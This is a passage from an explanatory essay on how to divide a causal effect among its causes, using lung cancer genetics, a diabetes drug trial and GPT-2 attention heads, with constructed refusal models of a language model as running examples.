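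Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, argue against degrees of causation between particular events. They imagine that one author had the paper's guiding idea, another put in the most hours and a third wrote most of the words. Each of these facts can matter for some purpose, but they see no sensible way to choose one as the degree of causation. They also argue that combining rankings of the authors on these measures does not help, by adapting a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. It shows that no rule for merging several rankings into one can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions, such as that no single ranking always decides the result.

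Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that a measure can be useful without being unique. A person's low blood sugar one morning may result from diabetes, exercise the day before, an insulin dose and breakfast. To prevent a recurrence, the person needs to know which of these mattered most. They can use estimates of how each affected the probability, timing or severity of the episode without merging the estimates into one score. This seems right, but it supports only the second claim. Baron and colleagues could accept all of those estimates and still deny that any of them is the true degree of causation.

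Illari and colleagues also review experiments that may explain why people call phenylketonuria a genetic disease. When two causes are both necessary, people tend to give more credit to the less probable one. For example, if winning a prize requires both rolling a six and tossing heads, they rate the six as more of a cause. The enzyme defect is rare and phenylalanine is in almost everyone's food, so people blame the defect. This choice reflects how people select causes, and in a clinic where every child had the defect, they would blame the phenylalanine instead.

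Defenders of attributable fractions say they are useful for prevention because they estimate how much disease would disappear without the exposure. Levine thinks this interpretation can be valuable, unlike attempts to partition causality, but only if we can name an intervention that would produce the reduction without changing any other risk factor. For example, eliminating obesity through diet and exercise would affect mortality differently from eliminating it through liposuction, and a single fraction for obesity might not match either effect.

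By that standard, the two 100% figures for phenylketonuria are not equally useful. Doctors can lower a newborn's phenylalanine intake, but no routine treatment removes the inherited defect. Even the dietary figure doesn't show whose diet should change. Restricting every child's diet would prevent the disease but put 11,999 of every 12,000 children on a needless diet, while screening achieves the same result by treating one. Anyone reporting a percentage of refusals should likewise specify the intervention and the prompts. "Half of these refusals would disappear if we suppressed this representation on these prompts" is a testable prediction, even if another intervention would eliminate 80% of the same refusals.

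## A gene, smoking and lung cancer: the four-way decomposition

Unlike the enzyme defect in phenylketonuria, an inherited cause of lung cancer may also change people's exposure to the cause it interacts with, in this case smoking. Some genetic variants in the 15q25 region of chromosome 15 are more common in people with lung cancer. The region contains genes for receptors that nicotine acts on, and smokers who carry the variants tend to smoke slightly more. Wang, Broderick and colleagues (2011) studied 4,343 people with lung cancer and 1,479 controls in *Chromosome 15q25 (CHRNA3-CHRNA5) Variation Impacts Indirectly on Lung Cancer Risk*, and found that each copy of a risk variant was associated with smoking about one extra cigarette a day.

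Researchers disagreed about whether the variants cause cancer directly or only by making people smoke more. Wang and colleagues argued for the indirect route. But the variants might also make smoking more dangerous, which would raise the risk even for people who would have smoked as much without them. The three-way identity has no separate term for this. Its pure direct effect holds each person's smoking at the level it would have had without the variants, and for many people that level is not zero. This effect therefore combines the harm the variants would do to nonsmokers with the extra harm they do by interacting with smoking they did not cause. In 2014, VanderWeele split the pure direct effect into these two parts, making four terms.

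### The four terms

Suppose for simplicity that people either carry the variants (A = 1) or do not (A = 0), and either smoke (M = 1) or do not (M = 0). Y₁₀ is a person's outcome with the variants and without smoking, and Y₀₀, Y₀₁ and Y₁₁ follow the same pattern. M₀ and M₁ record whether the person would smoke without the variants and with them. Write I for the additive interaction, which has the same form as in the refusal models:

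I = Y₁₁ − Y₁₀ − Y₀₁ + Y₀₀

The four-way decomposition is then

Total effect = (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀) + I × M₀ + I × (M₁ − M₀) + (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) × (M₁ − M₀)

| Term | Formula | Question about the variants |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | Y₁₀ − Y₀₀ | How much would they raise the risk if nobody smoked? |
| Reference interaction | I × M₀ | How much extra harm do they do by interacting with smoking that would happen anyway? |
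| Mediated interaction | I × (M₁ − M₀) | How much extra harm do they do by interacting with smoking that they cause? |
| Pure indirect effect | (Y₀₁ − Y₀₀) × (M₁ − M₀) | How much harm comes from the smoking they cause, if that smoking is only as dangerous as it is for noncarriers? |

We can check the formula for three kinds of people. For someone who would never smoke, M₀ and M₁ are both 0, so only the controlled direct effect remains. For someone who would smoke either way, M₀ and M₁ are both 1, so the controlled direct effect and the reference interaction sum to Y₁₁ − Y₀₁, the effect of the variants on a smoker. For someone who smokes only because of the variants, M₀ is 0 and M₁ is 1. The reference interaction is 0, and the other three terms sum to Y₁₁ − Y₀₀, the difference between a smoking carrier and a nonsmoking noncarrier.

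The two interaction terms differ in where the mediator comes from. Ikram and VanderWeele illustrate this with prion diseases such as Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease. A genetic variant makes certain brain proteins unstable. Eventually one of them misfolds and makes other unstable proteins misfold, in a chain reaction that ends in dementia. The unstable proteins are the exposure and the first misfolded protein is the mediator. Since the exposure produces the mediator and the two act together, this is mediated interaction. If the first misfolded protein came from outside the body instead, the same chain reaction would count as reference interaction. Any cell deaths that the first misfolded protein caused without the other unstable proteins would count as part of the pure indirect effect.

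### The lung cancer estimates

VanderWeele applied the decomposition to data on 1,836 people with lung cancer and 1,452 controls from a study at Massachusetts General Hospital. The exposure was having two copies of one variant at 15q25.1 rather than none, and the mediator was cigarettes smoked per day. The analysis included only white participants and adjusted for sex, age, education and years of smoking.

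A study that recruits people because they have cancer cannot measure how common the cancer is, so its results are relative risks. People with two copies had 1.77 times the risk of people with none. The excess relative risk is 1.77 − 1 = 0.77, which the decomposition splits into four terms.

| Term | Share of the total (95% interval) | Excess relative risk (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect, at zero cigarettes | 39% (−11% to 89%) | 0.30 (−0.19 to 0.79) |
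| Reference interaction | 55% (8% to 101%) | 0.42 (0.11 to 0.73) |
| Mediated interaction | 4% (−3% to 11%) | 0.034 (−0.02 to 0.09) |
| Pure indirect effect | 2% (−1% to 5%) | 0.014 (−0.01 to 0.04) |
| Total | 100% | 0.77 (0.33 to 1.21) |

At least four percentages could now describe the role of smoking:

- Mediation alone accounts for 0.014 / 0.77 = 2%.
- The proportion mediated, which adds the mediated interaction, is (0.014 + 0.034) / 0.77 = 6%, with an interval from −3% to 15%.
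- The share involving interaction is (0.42 + 0.034) / 0.77 = 59%, with an interval from 9% to 109%.
- The proportion eliminated, the part of the effect that would disappear if nobody smoked, is (0.42 + 0.034 + 0.014) / 0.77, or about 61%.

All four figures use the same estimates, so sampling error does not explain the spread between 2% and 61%. But the sampling error is also large, and of the four terms, only the reference interaction has an interval that excludes zero. The proportion eliminated is 100% minus the controlled direct effect's share, so it is just as uncertain as that share, with an interval from 11% to 111%. Large meta-analyses found no association between the variants and lung cancer in people who had never smoked. If that is right, the controlled direct effect is close to zero and the proportion eliminated is close to 100%.

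The 6% also depends on how researchers measure smoking. *Role of Nicotine Dependence on the Relationship between Variants* (2014) used nicotine dependence as the mediator for variants in the same region, and attributed about 15% of their association with lung adenocarcinoma to it. *Association Between Genetic Variants on Chromosome 15q25 Locus and Objective Measures* (Munafò, Timofeeva and colleagues, 2012) used cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine that blood tests can detect. Among the 2,932 smokers they studied, each copy of a risk variant was associated with higher cotinine. Adjusting for the number of cigarettes people reported reduced this association by only 18%, so carriers seem to take in more smoke than their cigarette counts suggest. From the extra cotinine alone, Munafò and colleagues predicted that each copy would multiply the odds of lung cancer by 1.31, close to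 the 1.32 that an earlier study had reported. They concluded that tobacco exposure probably mediates the effect "largely, if not wholly".

This may change how to read the 55% for reference interaction. If carriers inhale more deeply, each cigarette would harm them more than it harms noncarriers. Researchers who counted cigarettes would then find an interaction between the variants and smoking, whereas measuring the smoke inhaled would show them mediation. A researcher studying a language model could make a similar error by patching one direction when the self-representation also occupies another.

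### Mediated and eliminated

By the estimates above, the variants' effect would shrink by 61% in a world without cigarettes, even though smoking mediates only 6% of it. The difference is the 55% due to reference interaction. This part disappears if nobody smokes, because it needs smoking, but it isn't mediated, because the variants did not cause the smoking. *A further critique of the analytic strategy of adjusting for covariates* (2004) similarly warns that a pure indirect effect equal to 50% of the total would not imply that blocking the mediator prevents half of the cases due to the exposure.

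The eliminated part is the total effect minus the controlled direct effect. In the four-way decomposition, it equals the pure indirect effect plus the two interaction terms, so it is the part of the effect that involves mediation, interaction or both. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (2022) argues that this difference has no meaningful causal interpretation when there is interaction, because the controlled direct effect then varies with the level of the mediator. The decomposition does give it a causal interpretation, but the objection shows that nobody should call the difference an indirect effect.

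Naimi, Kaufman and MacLehose (2014), in *Mediation misgivings*, go further and argue that public health researchers would often do better to estimate controlled direct effects than pure or total ones. In one of their examples, women on hormone replacement therapy see doctors more often and so have more mammograms, which detect more breast cancers. A health service could offer every woman a mammogram, and the controlled direct effect is the effect hormone therapy would have under that policy. The pure and total effects are defined by giving some women the screening each would have had if her treatment had been different. No health service could arrange this, because nobody knows what that screening would have been.

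Defenders of pure and total effects reply that these effects can reveal mechanisms even if they do not correspond to a policy. Naimi and colleagues doubt that knowing a mechanism is much use in epidemiology if nobody can act on it. For refusals, which measure to use depends on the claim. The proportion eliminated fits the claim that removing the representation would reduce the difference in refusals between the two kinds of request by N percent, while the proportion mediated fits the claim that N percent of the difference arises because one kind of request activates the representation more.

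### What a causal reading assumes

The four terms sum to the total in any dataset by arithmetic. But to interpret them as effects, researchers have to rule out other explanations for the associations. The usual concern is confounding, in which a third factor affects two of the variables.

| Source of bias | Possible example in the lung cancer study | Terms at risk |
|---|---|---|
| A common cause of exposure and outcome | Ancestry, if it affects who has the variants and who gets cancer | All four |
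| A common cause of mediator and outcome | A job with toxic dust whose workers also smoke more | All four |
| A common cause of exposure and mediator | Ancestry, if it affects who has the variants and how much people smoke | All except the controlled direct effect |
| A common cause of mediator and outcome that the exposure itself affects | Years of smoking, if carriers start younger | All except the controlled direct effect |

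Researchers can handle the first three problems by measuring the common causes and adjusting for them. Standard adjustment does not solve the last one, because the common cause there is a second mediator. Such a mediator is plausible here. Munafò and colleagues list the age at which people start smoking among the traits that studies have linked to variants in this region, and years of smoking could affect both daily consumption and cancer.

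A randomized trial ensures that the exposure shares no common causes with the mediator or the outcome, but it doesn't randomize the mediator, so people with different values of the mediator may not be comparable. VanderWeele (2016), in *Mediation Analysis*, describes a trial in which cognitive behavioral therapy reduced symptoms of depression. Patients who received the therapy were also more likely to take antidepressants, so the researchers wondered whether the drugs explained the benefit. A simple regression made antidepressants look harmful. The likely reason is that patients in more difficult circumstances, such as those who had lost a loved one, were more likely to take the drugs.

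The most disputed assumption is called a cross-world assumption because it relates two situations that cannot both occur. After adjustment for measured characteristics, Yₐₘ must be independent of the value the mediator would take under the other exposure. For lung cancer, this means that among people with the same measured characteristics, how much a person would smoke without the variants must be unrelated to the risk that person would face with the variants and some fixed amount of smoking. Naimi and colleagues object that no experiment could test this assumption, since nobody can both have and lack the variants.

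VanderWeele offers a partial solution. One can imagine giving each carrier an amount of smoking drawn at random from similar people who lack the variants, rather than the amount that carrier would have smoked without them. This version of the four terms does not need the cross-world assumption, but it describes what would happen if smoking were randomly assigned, not how the variants act in any particular person. The proportion eliminated requires even fewer assumptions. It uses only the total effect and the controlled direct effect, so confounding between exposure and mediator doesn't matter, but researchers cannot tell how much of the eliminated part is mediation and how much is interaction.

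Researchers can run the crossed conditions directly in a language model, so they don't need the cross-world assumption there. But they still have to choose the level at which to fix the mediator when they compute the controlled direct effect.

### Choosing the level of the mediator

Zero cigarettes is a natural reference level for smoking, but a self-representation may not have one. To see how much this matters, take the refusal probabilities of the first constructed model and suppose that the self-representation is active in some requests of each kind:

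| Request | Self-representation | Probability of refusal | Share of these requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Inactive | 0.05 | 70% |
| Benign | Active | 0.15 | 30% |
| Harmful | Inactive | 0.45 | 20% |
| Harmful | Active | 0.95 | 80% |

The model refuses 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 8% of benign requests and 0.20 × 0.45 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 85% of harmful ones. The total effect is therefore 0.77. (It is a coincidence that this equals the excess relative risk for lung cancer.) The additive interaction is still 0.40. If the self-representation's activity is unrelated to anything else that affects refusal within each kind of request, the terms are

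- controlled direct effect: 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40
- reference interaction: 0.40 × 0.30 = 0.12
- mediated interaction: 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.20
- pure indirect effect: 0.10 × (0.80 − 0.30) = 0.05

These calculations fix the self-representation off. A researcher could equally fix it on. The controlled direct effect is then 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80, and the reference interaction has to change by the same amount in the opposite direction:

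| Term | Self-representation fixed off | Self-representation fixed on |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled direct effect | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Reference interaction | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| Mediated interaction | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Pure indirect effect | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Total effect | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Proportion eliminated | 48% | −4% |

*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes the reference level as "arbitrarily chosen" and gives the general form of the reference interaction, which is the change in the exposure's effect when the mediator moves from the chosen level to the level it would have at baseline. If the chosen level is the self-representation fixed on, the mediator moves from always active to active in 30% of cases. The exposure's effect falls from 0.80 to 0.52, so the reference interaction is −0.28. The two mediated terms don't depend on the chosen level, because they compare only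 levels that the requests produce.

The proportion mediated is (0.20 + 0.05) / 0.77 = 32% in both columns. But in the same model, fixing the self-representation eliminates about half of the effect or none of it, depending on whether it is fixed off or on. Fixing it off reduces refusals of benign requests from 8% to 5% and refusals of harmful ones from 85% to 45%, so the difference falls from 77 points to 40. Fixing it on raises the rates to 15% and 95%, and the difference grows slightly, to 80 points.

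Ablation experiments involve the same choice. When a researcher sets a feature to one value on every prompt, the remaining difference between two kinds of request is a controlled direct effect at that value. Suppose that an activation of zero means "off" here and that the refusal rate rises linearly with the activation. Zero ablation then eliminates 48% of the effect. Mean ablation over equal numbers of benign and harmful requests fixes the self-representation at 0.55 of its full strength. The controlled direct effect is then 0.40 + 0.40 × 0.55 = 0.62, so mean ablation eliminates only 19% of the effect. Two researchers could get these different results and both truthfully report that they had ablated the self-representation.

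### One percentage or four terms

If someone wants a single figure for mediation, VanderWeele prefers to count the mediated interaction as mediated because, like the pure indirect effect, it arises only if the exposure changes the mediator (here, if the variants affect how much people smoke). This argument supports 6% for lung cancer and 32% for the refusals, rather than 2% and 6%. But VanderWeele concedes that the mediated interaction is also a kind of direct effect, since it requires the exposure to do something besides changing the mediator. The appropriate figure may therefore depend on the context.

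VanderWeele's main recommendation is to report all four terms, so that readers can add up whichever ones answer their question. In the lung cancer study, readers would also see that interaction with existing smoking matters much more than mediation, which they could not tell from the 6% alone. But the first two terms depend on the reference level, so the report is complete only if it also states that level and why the researcher chose it.

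Turning the terms into percentages causes further trouble when some are positive and others negative. In *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, Hilkens, Hammerton and colleagues (2024) analyzed a six-month trial of aerobic exercise for Parkinson's disease, with fitness as the mediator. Among the 114 patients analyzed, exercise improved scores for movement problems by 3.8 points relative to the control group. The controlled direct effect accounted for 72% of this, the reference interaction for −6%, the mediated interaction for 12% and the pure indirect effect for 22%. They gave these percentages as an illustration and warned that researchers should generally not calculate them when effects have opposite signs. *manymome* (2023), a package for the statistical language R, follows a similar rule and calculates a proportion mediated only if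 all the effects have the same sign.

The −6% is small enough to ignore, and its interval includes zero. When causes are redundant, however, the percentages can be seriously misleading. In the second constructed model of refusal, either part alone was nearly enough to cause a refusal. If its self-representation is also active in 30% of benign requests and 80% of harmful ones, the model refuses 26% of benign requests and 92% of harmful ones, so the total effect is 0.66. With the self-representation fixed off, the four terms are 0.75, −0.165, −0.275 and 0.35, or 114%, −25%, −42% and 53% of the total. The proportion eliminated is −14%, even though switching off the self-representation reduces refusals of benign requests from 26% to 5% and of harmful ones from 92% to 80%. The percentage is negative only because benign refusals fall further, which widens the gap between the two.

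Whether the terms have the same sign can also depend on the reference level. In the first model, all four terms are positive when the self-representation is fixed off, so percentages seem permissible. When it is fixed on, the reference interaction is −0.28 and the warning applies, although the model and its refusals are the same. A researcher can avoid this problem by reporting the refusal rates with and without the intervention for each kind of request.

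## A diabetes drug trial: dividing the interaction with Shapley values

The four-way decomposition gives the interaction its own terms, but a statement such as "N percent of refusals are driven by self-interest" cannot report them separately. Anyone who wants a single share for each cause needs a rule for dividing the interaction. The best-known rule comes from Lloyd Shapley's 1953 paper on cooperative games. A cause's Shapley share is the effect of switching it on, averaged over every order in which a researcher could switch on the causes. *Estimating Treatment Effects Through Intermediate-Event Pathways with Multi-State Data* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule to divide the survival benefit of a diabetes drug among the paths that could produce it.

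The data come from the LEADER trial, which randomly assigned 9,340 people with type 2 diabetes and a high cardiovascular risk to the drug liraglutide or a placebo. Over the first 54 months, liraglutide added an average of 0.36 months of life per patient, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.71. The drug also reduced two kinds of event that can precede death: major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, and microvascular events, here meaning kidney or eye damage. A patient can die without either event, after only one of them, or after both in either order, so there are five paths to death.

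Each kind of event changes the risk of the other. As with years of smoking in the lung cancer study, this means that the exposure affects a common cause of the mediator and the outcome. Deng and colleagues therefore estimate how fast patients in each arm make each transition, for example from no event to a first cardiovascular event, rather than pure and total effects. They then calculate what would happen if some transitions occurred at the liraglutide rate and the rest at the placebo rate. This needs no cross-world assumption, but they acknowledge that such a mixture is hypothetical and does not correspond to an intervention on a biological mechanism.

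### Path effects that sum to twice the total

To measure the effect of a path, Deng and colleagues switch every transition on it from the placebo rate to the liraglutide rate. The other transitions can be held at either rate, so each path has two effects. The table gives both, in months of life gained, next to the Shapley share.

| Path to death | Other transitions at placebo rates | Other transitions at liraglutide rates | Shapley share |
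|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier event | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| Cardiovascular event | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.23 |
| Microvascular event | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Cardiovascular, then microvascular event | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Microvascular, then cardiovascular event | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.36 |

If the other transitions were held at placebo rates, the path through a cardiovascular event would account for 128% of the benefit, and the shares of all five paths, each calculated this way, would add up to more than 220%.

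Interaction explains part of this excess. Preventing heart attacks saves more lives if heart attacks are often fatal, so the effect of one transition depends on the rates of the others. But the interaction is small in this trial. When the seven transitions are changed one at a time, their effects sum to 0.39 months with the others at placebo rates and to 0.33 with the others at liraglutide rates, both close to the total of 0.36. Most of the excess arises because the paths overlap. Two of them begin with a first cardiovascular event, so both include the full gain of about 0.36 months from slowing that transition.

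### Averaging over every order

If we switch each transition to its liraglutide rate in turn, the gains sum to the total effect, but their sizes depend on the order, as in the refusal models. *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a method that switches pathways off in one fixed order. The effect through the first mediator then includes every interaction involving that pathway, and the direct effect includes none.

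Shapley's rule avoids choosing an order by averaging over all of them. The share of cause i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of causes and the sum runs over every set S of the other causes, including the empty set. |S| is the number of causes in S, and v(S) is the outcome when only the causes in S are on. The second bracket is what cause i adds to S, and the first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i.

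Deng and colleagues have seven groups of transitions, which they could switch in 5,040 orders. Each group is at either the placebo or the liraglutide rate, so those orders pass through only 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Estimating survival under all 128 is enough to calculate the shares of both the transitions and the paths.

When the transitions are the causes, the transition to a first cardiovascular event receives 0.35 of the 0.36 months, or 98%. When the paths are the causes, the path from a cardiovascular event to death receives the largest share, 0.23 months or 63%. The two paths that begin with a cardiovascular event split the 0.35 months because whichever comes first in an order is credited with all of it.

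Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, use the same formula to explain the predictions of machine learning models. They list four properties, or axioms, that only this formula satisfies:

- Efficiency: the shares sum to the total effect.
- Symmetry: two causes that add the same amount to every set of other causes receive equal shares.
- Null player: a cause that never adds anything receives zero.
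- Linearity: if an outcome is a weighted sum of two others, each cause's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in those two.

### Half of the interaction

With only two causes, there are two orders, and each counts for half. In the notation of the refusal models, the self-representation's share is

φ_self = ½ [Y_self − Y_neither] + ½ [Y_both − Y_rest]

The first bracket is the pure indirect effect and the second is the total indirect effect. Since the total indirect effect equals the pure one plus the interaction,

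φ_self = pure indirect effect + ½ INT

In the first refusal model, the self-representation receives 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30, or 33% of the total effect of 0.90, and everything else about the request receives 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. In the second model, where the causes are redundant, the self-representation receives 0.70 − 0.275 = 0.425, or 47%.

Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, arrive at the same average from a different requirement, that a mediator's share should not change when the baseline and new input are swapped. Unlike Lee's rule, the average meets this requirement, giving the self-representation 33% in either direction.

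But the 33% doesn't show that there is an interaction. The first refusal model has the same Shapley shares as the earlier additive example, 30 points and 60, although 40 of its 90 points come from interaction. In the additive example, suppressing the self-representation under the new request or activating it under the baseline one makes a 30-point difference, which matches its Shapley share. In the first refusal model, suppressing it makes a 50-point difference and activating it makes a 10-point difference, so the share predicts neither result.

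### Redescribing the same model

Suppose a model refuses only when the self-representation and a representation of danger are both active. Neither has any effect alone, so the Shapley value of each is half of the total effect.

Suppose a researcher then finds that the self-representation has two parts, both necessary. One encodes that the request is about an AI model, and the other that it is about this model in particular. There are now three jointly necessary causes, and each receives one third. The self-representation's share therefore rises to two thirds, although the model and all its refusals have not changed. With nine necessary parts, its share would be 90%. If the researcher instead kept the self-representation whole and divided the representation of danger into four necessary parts, the self-representation's share would fall to 20%.

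The first refusal model is less extreme, but splitting its self-representation into two parts that work only together still raises its share from 33% to 41%. The parts receive all of the 0.10 that needs no other cause and two thirds of the interaction of 0.40. With redundancy, splitting can lower the share instead. If the self-representation or danger alone is enough for refusal, each receives half, but dividing the self-representation into two necessary parts lowers its combined share to one third. The division makes no difference only when the effects of the parts and the other causes add.

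The LEADER results also depend on how events are grouped. A fatal heart attack in a patient with no earlier event is both a first cardiovascular event and a death. In the main analysis, Deng and colleagues group it with cardiovascular events, and switching the transitions into all other deaths then has no detectable effect on survival (−0.02 months). In a secondary analysis, they group the same fatal events with cardiovascular deaths, and switching the transitions into cardiovascular death then adds 0.33 months. These are effects with the other transitions at placebo rates, not Shapley shares, but the credit still moves from "events" to "deaths" when only the grouping changes. Deng and colleagues conclude from both analyses that the drug prolongs life mainly by preventing first cardiovascular events, fatal or not. This conclusion holds under either grouping because it explicitly counts the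 fatal events as first events.

Researchers can fix the grouping in advance. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) studies relapse in 845 people with colorectal cancer and treats a large set of gene measurements as one cause. This saves much computation, and the genes' share no longer depends on how many separate causes they are split into. But researchers still have to justify the grouping. "The genes" is at least a familiar category, whereas researchers who study language models must decide for themselves whether to count attention heads individually or in sets.

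### What happens when a cause is absent

The formula also requires a value v(S) for every combination of causes, so we must decide what it means for a cause to be absent. In the refusal models, an absent self-representation takes the value it has under the benign request. Heskes and colleagues instead start from the model's average prediction. If we use a similar baseline for the first refusal model, with each absent cause active half of the time independently of the other, the effect to be divided shrinks from 0.90 to 0.55 and the self-representation's share becomes 36%. With the original baseline, measuring refusal in log-odds instead of probabilities gives a share of 37%.

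These changes are small, but the results can change much more depending on whether switching on one cause also changes another. Heskes and colleagues discuss a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season, although the season affects the temperature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that winter days are usually 10 degrees colder than the yearly average and today is 12 degrees colder. If the model predicts 20 fewer rentals for each degree below average, it predicts 240 fewer rentals than average today.

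- Marginal Shapley values leave the temperature alone when the season changes. The season receives none of the 240.
- Causal Shapley values let the temperature follow the season. Winter accounts for 200 lost rentals if it comes first and none if the temperature is already set, so it receives 100, or 42%.
- Asymmetric causal Shapley values allow only orders in which causes come before their effects. The season comes first and receives 200, or 83%.

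Heskes and colleagues think the choice between the causal and asymmetric versions may depend on context. They reject the marginal version for explaining cases like this because it ignores root causes that act indirectly. But if the question is how the program computes its prediction, zero is the right answer for an input the program ignores.

A conditional version of Shapley values fills in absent causes with whatever usually accompanies the present ones, so it can give credit to a variable that is merely correlated with a cause. *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects* (Cho and Joseph, 2026) argues against Shapley shares of variance with an example in which the outcome depends on only one variable, but a second variable is correlated with the first. If the correlation is 0.9, the irrelevant variable receives about 40% of the variance. Activation patching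 avoids this particular error because it changes the representation itself.

### Other ways to divide the interaction

In the first refusal model, other rules give the self-representation anything from 0% to 41%.

| Rule | What the researcher assumes | Self-representation's share |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Every order counts equally | 33% |
| Causal Shapley | The whole request is one cause, and the self-representation follows it | 6% |
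| Asymmetric causal Shapley | As above, but the request always comes first | 0% |
| Proportional to separate effects | Causes with larger effects alone deserve more of the interaction | 20% |
| Proportional to losses on removal | Causes whose removal matters more deserve a larger share | 38% |
| Banzhaf | Every combination of the other causes counts equally | 33% |
| Integration along a path | The self-representation grows in step with the rest | 33% |
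| Integration along a path | The self-representation lags behind the rest | 41% |

The causal versions give the self-representation low figures because sending the harmful request already activates it. If the request comes first, it produces the whole rise of 0.90 and leaves nothing for the self-representation to add. These versions measure the request's contribution as a root cause, so a mediator usually gets a low figure. In one simulation by van de Wiel and colleagues, allowing only orders that put genes before disease state raised the genes from half as important as another variable to twice as important.

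The asymmetric rule also depends heavily on which causal links the researcher draws. Heskes and colleagues consider a network that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. If the inputs are independent, each input's share is 1/4 when the output is 1. If the researcher adds a causal link of zero strength from one input to the other, the asymmetric shares become 0 and 1/2, although neither the network nor the data has changed.

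Proportional division, which Cho and Joseph develop for variance and not for mediated effects, gives more of the interaction to stronger causes. For two causes, their formula reduces to

share of cause 1 = v₁₂ × v₁ / (v₁ + v₂)

where v₁ and v₂ are the values of the causes alone and v₁₂ is their joint value. With separate effects of 0.10 and 0.40, the self-representation receives 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.50 = 0.18, or 20%. But Cho and Joseph start from what is lost when each variable is removed. Those losses are 0.50 and 0.80 here, so the same formula gives 38%. Shapley's rule gives 33% from either starting point. Proportional division also requires that adding a cause never lowers the value, which rules out the LEADER paths, one of which has a share of −0.09 months.

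A cause's Banzhaf value is its average contribution over all combinations of the other causes, with each combination weighted equally. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, explain that, unlike a Shapley share, the Banzhaf value of a merged pair equals the sum of its parts' values. This solves only part of the problem of redescription. Dividing the self-representation in two gives three jointly necessary causes. Each makes a difference in only one of the four combinations of the other two, so it receives 1/4. The two parts of the self-representation together receive 1/2, the same as the undivided representation, but the danger representation falls from 1/2 to 1/4, and the values now sum to 3/4 of the effect. If a researcher rescales them to percentages, the self-representation's share is again two thirds.

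For exposures that vary continuously, such as cigarettes per day, Kawakami and Tian instead increase the exposure in tiny steps, divide the effect of each step into a direct and an indirect part, and add up the direct and indirect parts separately. Within each step, both changes are so small that their interaction is negligible. Kawakami and Tian prove that the two sums together equal the total effect under any form of interaction, as long as the effects change smoothly.

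The integral does not always divide the interaction in half, however. Let the exposure X run from 0 to 1, let the mediator M equal X, and let the outcome be XM. The direct and indirect parts are then 1/2 each. If the outcome is X²M, the mediator receives only 1/3, because

∫₀¹ x² dx = 1/3

and the remaining 2/3 is direct. Averaging the pure and total indirect effects would still give 1/2. The squared exposure counts like two of three jointly necessary causes, so the dependence on description comes back in another form.

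Requests do not lie on a natural scale from benign to harmful, so this method does not apply directly to refusals. A researcher could blend the activations from the two runs in gradually changing proportions, but would then have to choose a path. Even with the same endpoints, the self-representation in the first refusal model receives 33% if its strength grows in step with everything else, and 41% if it grows with the square.

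### What the axioms decide

Shapley shares have the advantage that their axioms make the convention explicit, so anyone who prefers another rule can say which axiom to give up. Asymmetric values violate symmetry, Banzhaf values violate efficiency, and proportional division violates linearity. A researcher who reports only the total indirect effect has also chosen how to divide the interaction, but often without saying so.

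The axioms may not justify this answer, however. In the first refusal model, linearity lets us divide each term of the three-way identity separately. The null player axiom and efficiency then assign each pure effect to its own cause, which nobody disputed. Only symmetry determines how to divide the disputed interaction of 0.40, and it does so by requiring equal shares.

Both causes are equally necessary for that 0.40, so the four runs give no reason to favor either. This is as much a reason to leave the 0.40 undivided as to split it equally, as symmetry requires. In phenylketonuria, Shapley's rule attributes 50% of the disease to genes and 50% to diet, although removing either cause prevents all of the harm.

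Giving interactions their own shares still leaves a choice of rule, because Tsai and colleagues show that the natural extensions of the four axioms no longer determine a unique answer. In their example, 11 people work on a task that needs at least two. Each person adds one unit of value, but each pair subtracts 0.1 through poor cooperation. An older rule that satisfies the extended axioms gives every pair an interaction of +0.1, while their own rule gives −0.091, which reflects the poor cooperation much better.

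With two causes, a researcher can report the interaction of 0.40 next to the two pure effects. Shapley's rule was designed for players who must divide all of a fixed payoff among themselves, but a model's refusals don't have to be fully divided among its representations.

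## Attention heads in GPT-2: shares that exceed the whole

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, shows the same problem in a real network. It has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Each head takes information from earlier words and adds it to the residual stream, a running total that all later layers read. The stream also carries what the other heads and earlier layers have added, so every head has a bypass, and the head's effect can depend on what the bypass carries.

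Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 completes an unfinished sentence like this one: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object. The model gives every possible next word a score called a logit, and the outcome measured is the logit difference, Mary's score minus John's. At zero the two names are equally likely, and each added point multiplies the odds in Mary's favor by about 2.7. The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and a difference that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

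Wang and colleagues traced most of this behavior to a circuit of 26 heads. Some of these heads detect that John occurs twice. Four others, the S-inhibition heads (S for subject), use this information to make the name movers attend less to John. The three name movers then copy the remaining name to the output. For comparison, Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to".

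### One head, two effects

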